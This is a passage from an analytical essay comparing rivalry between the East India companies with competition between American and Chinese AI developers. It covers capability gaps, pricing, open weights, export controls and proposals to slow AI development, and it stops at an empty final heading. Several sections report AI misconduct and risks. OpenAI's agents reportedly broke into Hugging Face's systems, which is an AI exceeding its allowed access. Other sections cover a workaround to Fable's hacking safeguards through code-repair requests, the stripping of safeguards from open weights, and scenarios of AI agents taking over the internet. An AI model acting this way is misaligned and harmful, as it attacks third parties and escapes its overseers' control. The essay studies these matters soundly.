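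The French economic historian Arnaud Orain, as summarised in the Dutch law journal NJB, sees Meta and Oracle as returning to the Dutch Company's pursuit of monopoly. Fair Observer describes the Dutch, English and French companies as rivals for countries, raw materials and trade routes. It treats the rivalry as a contest that England won and does not discuss whether the companies limited one another.

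Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, come closest to that question. Their subject is SpaceX, which launched nearly 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide in 2025, and they extend their argument to AI only in a clause. They argue that rivalry between states led governments to support their companies. England granted its charter partly to keep the Dutch from monopolising the spice trade, and governments later shielded their companies because they could not risk letting them fail. The Dutch Company took advantage of this by undermining its own government's efforts to make peace with Portugal and by resisting a settlement over Amboina for decades. If Marcuzzi and Terzi are right, a foreign rival weakens the home state's control over its company, which Dalrymple relies on.

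The history partly supports Marcuzzi and Terzi's argument that foreign rivalry made governments lenient toward the companies. Parliament passed its main controls on the English Company in 1773 and 1784, when the French had lost their military power in India and the Dutch were weakening. But James I would not risk his alliance with the Dutch for the Company's sake after Amboina, and in 1698 Parliament chartered a competitor to it while the Dutch Company was still the larger trader. Marcuzzi and Terzi also give other reasons for leniency, such as the Company's loans to the state and politicians' shares in it, which would have existed without a Dutch rival.

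### An argument in four premises

None of these writers argues that AI developers in different states would restrain one another as the English and Dutch companies sometimes did. The argument set out here is a reconstruction. It concludes that a leading developer cannot charge or demand whatever it likes, because a rival in another state is ready to take its customers. It needs four premises:

- Strength: a foreign rival stays strong enough to matter.
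- Exit: those who depend on one firm can turn to the other.
- Separation: the rivals do not divide the field between them.
- Conflict: hostility between the home states limits the firms more than it arms them.

The two East India companies met the strength premise for most of their history, but a rival can survive without being as strong as its competitor. Dalrymple puts the Dutch share of seaborne trade round the Cape at about 72 per cent in the 1710s, when the English were already buying heavily in Bengal. Marcuzzi and Terzi measure such shares by outbound tonnage, which probably overstates the Dutch lead because the Dutch Company kept many ships in Asia to trade between ports there.

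A rival's strength also depends on its own government. Dalrymple recounts how Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within days the Chinese government had stopped the flotation of his financial firm Ant Group, worth over $310 billion, and it later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. Customers outside China have no say in such decisions.

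The premise that people can switch companies was easy to meet in a pepper port, because either company's ships could carry the same pepper. Suppose a government runs its tax office on one AI developer's model and pays by the year. A foreign rival would charge 8 million a year, but moving the records, rewriting the software and testing it again would cost 6 million. Over a three-year contract, the first developer can charge up to 10 million a year before the government would save money by switching. If moving cost only 1.5 million, the ceiling would be 8.5 million. The rival's price limits the first developer's price in both cases, but the cost of switching determines how closely. Stanger's proposal for moving a user's history therefore matters to the argument.

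Turning to a rival can also create a new dependence. The leaders of Way and Run sought protection from the English and had to promise them all the islands' nutmeg in return. A country that cannot audit or replicate one AI developer's model probably cannot audit or replicate a rival's either.

The assumption that the two companies were separate rivals formally broke down in 1619, when a treaty divided the spice and pepper trade between them. Rivals can also grow close without a treaty. Ruoss finds that from the 1650s, officials of the two companies built shared networks for trade, capital and communication. Today's large technology firms raise the same worry that rivals will grow close. The Centre for European Reform's *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* urges competition authorities to make sure that these firms compete fiercely "rather than peacefully co-exist".

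Governments could also divide the market without any agreement between firms. *From Madras to Menlo Park* (Jovial, 2025) describes Big Tech as carving the world into digital colonies for the United States and China. A country that could buy only from American developers would still have several to choose from, but it could no longer turn to a Chinese one.

The conflict premise is the hardest to judge, because the same quarrel can help one firm and harm another. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, classify relations between states and AI firms by whether each side strengthens or weakens the other. Subsidies and favourable rules strengthen a state's own firms, while American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. If the controls work, they also leave American developers with a weaker foreign rival. The Dutch Republic did something similar when it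 denied ships and sailors to the French company of 1604. Conflict between the home states can therefore undermine the strength premise.

Writers also disagree about whether governments would control companies in such a conflict or the reverse. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes firms such as Nvidia as increasingly tools of American policy. Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, stress that the English Company came to act against the Crown's aims.

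### Differences in structure

| Feature | The East India companies | AI developers | Premises affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal monopoly | One per home state, by charter | None | Strength |
| Armed force | Their own soldiers and warships | None of their own; some sell to armed forces | Exit, conflict |
| Territory | Ports and islands, later Bengal | None | Exit |
| Firms per home state | Usually one | Several in the United States and in China | Strength, conflict |
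| Speed of communication | About two years for a round trip | Seconds | Separation, conflict |
| Copying the product | Easy for pepper, hard for fine spices | Easy once a developer publishes its model | Strength, exit |

The charters protected each company from competitors at home, which helped it last long enough to be a rival abroad. No law reserves a national market for one AI developer, so a foreign rival could lose its place to a competitor from its own country. This would barely weaken the check on company power if the competitor were as strong. A monopoly can also form without a charter. SpaceX launched 94 per cent of American mass to orbit in 2025, although NASA had tried to keep competitors in business. Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute this to costs that fall with every launch. AI development could concentrate in the same way. Mukunda thinks the current valuations of AI firms make sense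 only if one of them gains a monopoly.

A country can leave an AI developer more safely because the developer has no army. The Dutch Company closed Makassar and Banten to the English by force, which no AI developer can do to a country that buys from its rival. The developer's home state might shut out the rival instead, by threatening sanctions or withdrawing military help. A conflict can also enrich the firms. Dalrymple says the Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, today's technology giants may lack the Company's economic and military power but arguably have more cultural and political influence.

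*Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) adds that technology companies control no territory and depend on states for legal and operational support. This strengthens the exit premise, because a company that controls territory can draw income from people who cannot leave. After 1765, Bengal's taxes paid for much of the cloth that the English Company sent home. An AI developer must raise its money from customers and investors, and it loses income as soon as customers leave.

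The United States and China each have several AI developers. If one Chinese developer failed, another might take its place, and a government with several suppliers can risk a quarrel with one of them, as Washington has with Anthropic. The leniency that Marcuzzi and Terzi expect towards SpaceX is therefore less likely for any single AI developer. But competition at home also reduces the effect of a foreign rival. If a second American developer would have offered the tax office 8 million a year anyway, the Chinese offer of 8 million made no difference.

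Faster communication weakens the separation premise. The pepper companies could not see each other's cargoes in advance, but an AI developer can see a rival's published price at once and match it the same day, so a price cut wins few customers before the rival responds. Economists expect this to help sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Home governments can also act faster, and one could order a developer to cut off a foreign country within hours.

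Copying helps rivals grow stronger and helps customers leave. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take the copies back. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors, whose practices a state will struggle to track. Stanger describes a new laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion weights, which she considers close to the most advanced models. A customer with such a laptop might not need another firm to switch to.

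A published model becomes outdated, though, so customers who want the next version still need a developer willing to release it. Stanger also warns that an AI agent on a personal computer may run under permissions that its vendor can change. Developers that keep their weights private are closer to the Dutch on Banda, because customers can buy the model's output but cannot get a copy of the model.

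## Whether a foreign rival limits a leading AI firm's hold on its customers

Chinese AI developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a customer who dislikes an American firm's terms can often switch to one of them. How much this limits the American firm depends on how closely the Chinese models match its own and how hard it is for the customer to switch.

### How far the rivals trail

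Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. This count treats Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American firm Alphabet, as American. No other European developer has reached the frontier, and comparisons mostly leave out European firms such as France's Mistral.

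In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. But the frontier has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points takes about seven months (our arithmetic). The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because scores rise in jumps as developers release models, and the lag depends on which older model counts as the match. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's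 models and measure the distance between the lines.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

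CAISI estimates a model's ability from which questions it gets right and how hard they are. It put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so by our arithmetic V4 Pro has about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half of the time.

Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests are more trustworthy. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

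*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI does not claim that open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese model, was still well below the newest closed models in joint tests in July.

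Estimates from the second half of 2026 are closer to Epoch AI's seven-month average than to its four-month figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these newer estimates, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives one for Chinese models across dozens of tests.

| Published in 2026 | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
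| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months (from release dates) |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, reasoning about pictures | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| December | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, general ability | 6½ months |

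Some evidence suggests a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on LiveBench, a public test. But both models scored above 80, which leaves little room to show a difference, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. In November the Israeli security firm A Security built websites with hidden flaws and set seven models to find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run, more than any of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. This is a good result on fresh material, but the firm did not test Anthropic's models and used only one kind of task.

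The gap between American and Chinese models matters to a customer only if the job needs the newest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. An American developer's newest abilities are a little like nutmeg, which buyers could get from only one seller, but after about six months they become more like pepper, which competing companies sold.

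### Prices, and what moved them

AI developers charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. The table compares Chinese and American prices in 2026.

| What the customer buys | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking task both models always solve (AISI) | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| The same, for an older pair (AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
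| A million tokens of input (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.74 | GPT-5.4 mini: $0.75 |
| A million tokens of output (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $3.48 | GPT-5.4 mini: $4.50 |

By AISI's figures, V4 Pro is about 45 times cheaper than an American model of similar hacking ability. CAISI looked for an American model that matched V4 Pro in general ability and price, and found OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. On seven tests, V4 Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini for the tasks both could solve. A customer who needed only that level of ability could therefore buy it from OpenAI at roughly the Chinese price. GPT-5.4 mini may be like the Indian trader in the imaginary pepper port, who would have matched the English price anyway, unless OpenAI priced it with DeepSeek in mind.

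The summer of 2026 is a better test, because American prices changed within weeks. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes on 26 June, with the smallest, Luna, at $1 per million input tokens. On 30 July it cut Luna's price to 20 cents. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own published chart of quality against cost per task. OpenAI also cut the price of its middle model, Terra, by 20 per cent, and in August Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes these decisions to Chinese competition.

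Luna's price cut is the strongest evidence for Liu's view. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 already cost twice as much as Luna, so it gave OpenAI little reason to cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. But CAISI had tested V4 Pro two months before Luna's launch, so OpenAI presumably knew about its Chinese competitor when it set the original price of $1. The cut may instead reflect a fall in OpenAI's own costs in the following weeks, a worse reaction from customers than it expected, or competition from Google, which also sells small, cheap models.

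Competition among the American firms explains more of the price cuts on larger models. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive was considering a 75 per cent price cut on its flagship model to compete with Anthropic's Claude and cheap Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* describes the contest mainly as one between OpenAI and Anthropic. Among about 120,000 companies that use the two firms' tools, Anthropic's share of spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens, down from $5 for its predecessor in June, while Anthropic had gone only from $5 to $4 with its new Opus. Without Chinese developers, the two firms would probably still have cut the prices of their best models, but Luna's price would probably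 have stayed closer to a dollar.

Chinese AI developers have gained many users but little revenue. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that their models handled about 48 per cent of requests in one October week on OpenRouter, a platform that offers programmers many firms' models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together handled 40 per cent. DeepSeek's cheapest service cost 15 cents per million tokens of input, less than a tenth of the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. American firms lose little revenue to them directly, but may have to lower their own prices to keep those losses small.

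### A supplier that cannot leave

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot abandon its customers as the English Company abandoned its port at Way in 1616, because the customers keep a copy. AISI notes that the provider cannot change or discontinue a published model once it is in use. Customers can run the model privately, adapt it and pay only for the computing.

Firms other than its maker can run a Chinese open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch's tables include versions of Chinese models that run on the American hosting services Fireworks and Together. Customers of these services need not send data to China, and if one service raises its price, another can offer the same model. The model therefore limits an American developer's hold on its customers even if the Chinese maker goes bankrupt or quarrels with its government.

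In the earlier example, moving to a foreign rival would cost the tax office 6 million, which let its first developer charge up to 10 million a year. Suppose the office can instead download a model that does the work and rent machines to run it for 5 million a year. Over three years this costs 21 million including the move, so the most the first developer can charge falls to 7 million a year. The office also avoids the risk that the foreign firm will raise its price in the fourth year.

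Hugging Face, an American company that hosts published AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. A firm under attack from one developer's agents has an obvious reason to want a model that this developer does not control. Hugging Face might also have got one from Anthropic or Google, and using a Chinese model in an emergency is a smaller step than moving a whole business to it. But because GLM-5.2's weights are published, neither OpenAI nor Z.ai could have withdrawn it during the attack.

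Attackers have the same freedom, since anyone with the weights can strip out a model's safeguards. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Developers also decide for each new model whether to publish its weights. Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Alibaba, which built a large following with open models, sells its larger Qwen 4 only as a service. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that the Chinese industry could go without profits until 2030, and it is hard to earn money from models that customers can download for free.

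### What can close the exit

Computing power is probably the most serious limit on Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much of it for AI as China does. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian rejects the common argument that China's abundant electricity will make up for this, because the scarce items are advanced chips and memory, which more power cannot replace. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai delayed its releases after Washington made it harder to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. American developers have also made it harder to learn from their models' answers, a method called distillation that many people credit for part of China's progress. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Tom's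 Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

A chip shortage doesn't affect models that are already public, but a customer needs machines to run them. A government without its own data centre must rent machines, often from an American cloud company, and then depends on that company instead of an AI developer. This is usually an improvement, because there are more cloud companies than frontier developers.

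Governments could also ban foreign models. The Business Times reports that Chinese models face growing regulatory scrutiny and possible bans in the United States after accusations of distillation. A ban would not delete existing copies, and hobbyists might ignore it, but banks and ministries, the customers with the most to spend, would comply. A ban would resemble the treaties that closed Makassar to the English, except that the buyer's own government would impose it.

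A developer can also keep its strongest systems off the market. For instance, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased. Most estimates of the lag count only models that a developer has sold or let testers use, so they understate the gap if American firms hold back more than Chinese ones do. A Chinese rival also puts little pressure on a firm to release a system that the rival cannot yet match. Customers can escape milder restrictions more easily. Some of Anthropic's customers disliked the limits it put on Fable 5 in June, and companies were already moving some work to cheaper Chinese models.

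Young software firms seem able to change AI suppliers easily. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software company Reevo, told the Wall Street Journal that his firm was shifting from Anthropic to OpenAI to cut costs and depend less on one supplier. He expected that it might shift again. The 70,000 business customers of the payments firm Ramp spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for part of September, and the order reversed within a week. But Ramp's and OpenRouter's customers lean towards technology companies, which write their own software and can change suppliers quickly. A tax office with years of records and approved procedures would find it much harder. Reevo also moved between two American firms, so its case is stronger evidence about the ease of switching than about foreign rivals.

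### When a few months could be decisive

The argument so far depends on a six-month lag meaning about the same thing from one year to the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, disputes this in a 2026 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, because only an AI system will find software flaws or detect fraud quickly enough. This protection works while several companies have systems of similar ability. She notes that ChatGPT and Claude are now fairly interchangeable, and that the top American companies have been within a few months of one another.

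She then supposes that AI systems become good enough to speed up AI research enormously. Each improvement helps produce the next, so a lead of the same few months contains far more progress. A company slightly ahead at that moment could soon have a system that no competitor's AI or human institution could resist. Police and armies would have to rely on that company, or it might keep the system for itself and use it to develop weapons. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the two were reasonably close in capability, which would not be true of rival systems in Cotra's scenario.

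If some measure of ability doubles at a steady pace, a rival's level as a share of the leader's is 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time). A rival four months behind has half the leader's level if the measure doubles every four months, but only one sixteenth if it doubles every month.

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
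| 7 months | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 9 months | 21% | 4% | 0.2% |

A Chinese developer would therefore fall much further behind than the American companies Cotra has in mind, which trail one another by less. But the table also shows that the gap may be temporary. A rival that follows the same path will also start doubling every month, and if the leader's growth later returns to its old pace, a rival four months behind will be back at half the leader's level four months after the slowdown. The lead is decisive only if the leader does something in the meantime that a rival cannot undo, as when the Dutch kept control of Banda's nutmeg even after the English Company had overtaken them in trade with Europe.

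Cotra says the outcome depends on how fast AI research accelerates. She considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety. She prefers two rules, enforced by outside inspectors. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would restore customers' ability to switch to a rival, which restricted release takes away, at least for customers the rival is allowed to serve, but it would also put dangerous systems on sale.

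There was little sign by 2026 that a self-sustaining loop had begun. If AI were speeding up its own research, progress should keep getting faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has instead risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when step-by-step reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. There was one clear acceleration, of 90 per cent, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. It roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of training by trial and reward, so a change of method explains it well enough.

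This evidence has limits. Equal gains on an index don't necessarily mean equal gains in what a system can do, and a loop might begin only after AI can do nearly all of the research. AI may also already be speeding up research just enough to make up for problems getting harder.

The lead of American models over Chinese ones grew in 2026 on one measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the best open model 9 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index in June. The gap was 18 points in November, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, and Chinese developers had lost access to some of their chips.

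## Conflict between home states and agreements among AI developers

Hostility between the American and Chinese governments affects how strong a foreign rival can become and how each government treats its own firms. Rival firms can restrain one another only if this hostility limits them more than it strengthens them. They must also keep competing instead of dividing the field, as the East India companies tried to do in 1619.

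### What governments do in the name of the race

The United States limits Chinese developers most directly through export controls, which are rules on what firms may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, citing China's military modernisation.

American governments have also cited China when helping their own firms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for faster permits for data centres and power plants, and contrasted America's stagnant generating capacity with the rapid growth of China's grid. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, in an order that described the country as in a race with adversaries. The same month the United States and partners such as Japan signed an agreement on supplies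 for the AI industry, which The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025) presents as an answer to China. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The chip controls would make no sense without a Chinese rival. Washington might have pursued the permits and the attack on state laws anyway, because American AI firms wanted both for commercial reasons and the administration favoured business in general. Competition with China may have been more a justification for those two decisions than the reason for them.

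Export controls can also restrict an American firm. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the White House used them to shut both models down. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, reports that officials acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model refused direct requests to hack, but anyone who asked it to fix a piece of code could learn the code's weaknesses. He objects that two older models found the same weaknesses easily, and that no developer can build a model that repairs code well without this side effect. The shutdown did not last, as Anthropic was later selling newer versions of Fable. The episode resembles the English Company's failure in Japan in 1673, when the king's foreign policy closed a market that his subjects were trying to enter.

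### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The negotiations failed, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes. In February 2026 Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.

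The Pentagon used two separate legal rules to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the legal test is what a supplier does. The judges found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the contract allowed.

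The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Other federal agencies can still buy it. The loss was small for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of the contract, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an unusual case of a government limiting a developer, since the government was objecting to the developer's own restrictions on what the government could do. If the Pentagon had won the original argument, Anthropic would have had less control over its product and the state would have had more power over the people it watches. The dispute also has little to do with China, since the judges' reasoning would apply in peacetime to any supplier that can alter its product after delivery.

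Conflict between the two governments has so far weakened the Chinese firms more than it has limited the American ones. Washington has helped American firms with electricity and permits and has resisted new rules for them, and it took its harshest measures against one firm that had argued with it.

### A model of a race

Many people who want an agreement think that a close race makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system and only one can win.

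Each team has a skill level, which in the simplest version is a random number between 0 and 1. Each team then chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which ranges from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

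Suppose *n* teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level, *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, *d*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *d*. Each race that it wins instead of loses is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so it gains *d* × *es*.
- It would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races its system is now more likely to fail, which costs it *d* ÷ *n*.

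Each team cuts safety until the gain from a further cut equals the harm, which gives a safety level of *s* = 1 ÷ (*n* × *e*), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With two teams and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If the teams know one another's skill, the leader only has to choose a safety level low enough that the team behind will not try to overtake. With a lead of *g*, that level is *g* ÷ *e*, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks. The table shows the average chance of disaster under each assumption (our calculation from the model).

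| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Knowing the rivals' skill also raises it, which surprised the model's inventors.

A binding agreement would help every team in the model. If two teams with full enmity both promised a safety level of 1 and could check that the other kept the promise, each would win half the time with no disaster, for an average payoff of 0.5. Without the agreement, each still wins half the time, but the winner's system works only half the time, so the average payoff is 0.25. However, the model has no customers, so it leaves out any harm that an agreement between sellers might do to them.

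Its numbers are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or say how much a given precaution slows a team. It also makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the race ends when one team wins, whereas AI developers have so far released one model after another and still have competitors. The second is that carelessness hurts a team only if disaster follows. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), point out that customers, liability law and regulators usually give firms reasons to make safe products. These reasons are weaker for harms to people outside the firm's market.

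*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, compares races of different lengths. In its model, developers who ignore safety tend to win when the prize is close, and this is when regulation can help most. When the prize is far off, society can sometimes do better if developers take more risks, because the benefits arrive sooner. Rules that apply to everyone in all conditions can then do harm. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how close developers are to a prize that would decide the race.

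### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, and he thought that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

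His essay links its title phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter of July 2026. Such a letter puts no legal duty on the people who sign it, and it is not clear that any Chinese developer did. Amodei's own plan had three steps:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
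- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and would take seriously the problem of checking that they complied.

Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Musk's version would leave a developer free to use a dangerous system inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

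American lawmakers asked for more. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, criminal penalties, and liability for harm. Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. The press reported responses from American executives and politicians, but none from a Chinese developer.

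On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes this limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

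Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In a statement the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own results. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complained that it was making major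 safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Publishing perplexity scores would let each developer see how close its rivals are, and in the race model that kind of knowledge raises the risk, as the table shows. Embedded evaluators would show whether a rival is taking the precautions it promised, information that the teams in the model lack when they want to make a deal. Evaluators therefore look like the safer starting point, though OpenAI needs some shared measure of progress for thresholds to mean the same thing at every company.

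Both pauses show that a developer can slow down alone, at least for weeks, but both were voluntary and followed frightening incidents.

### What the governments agreed

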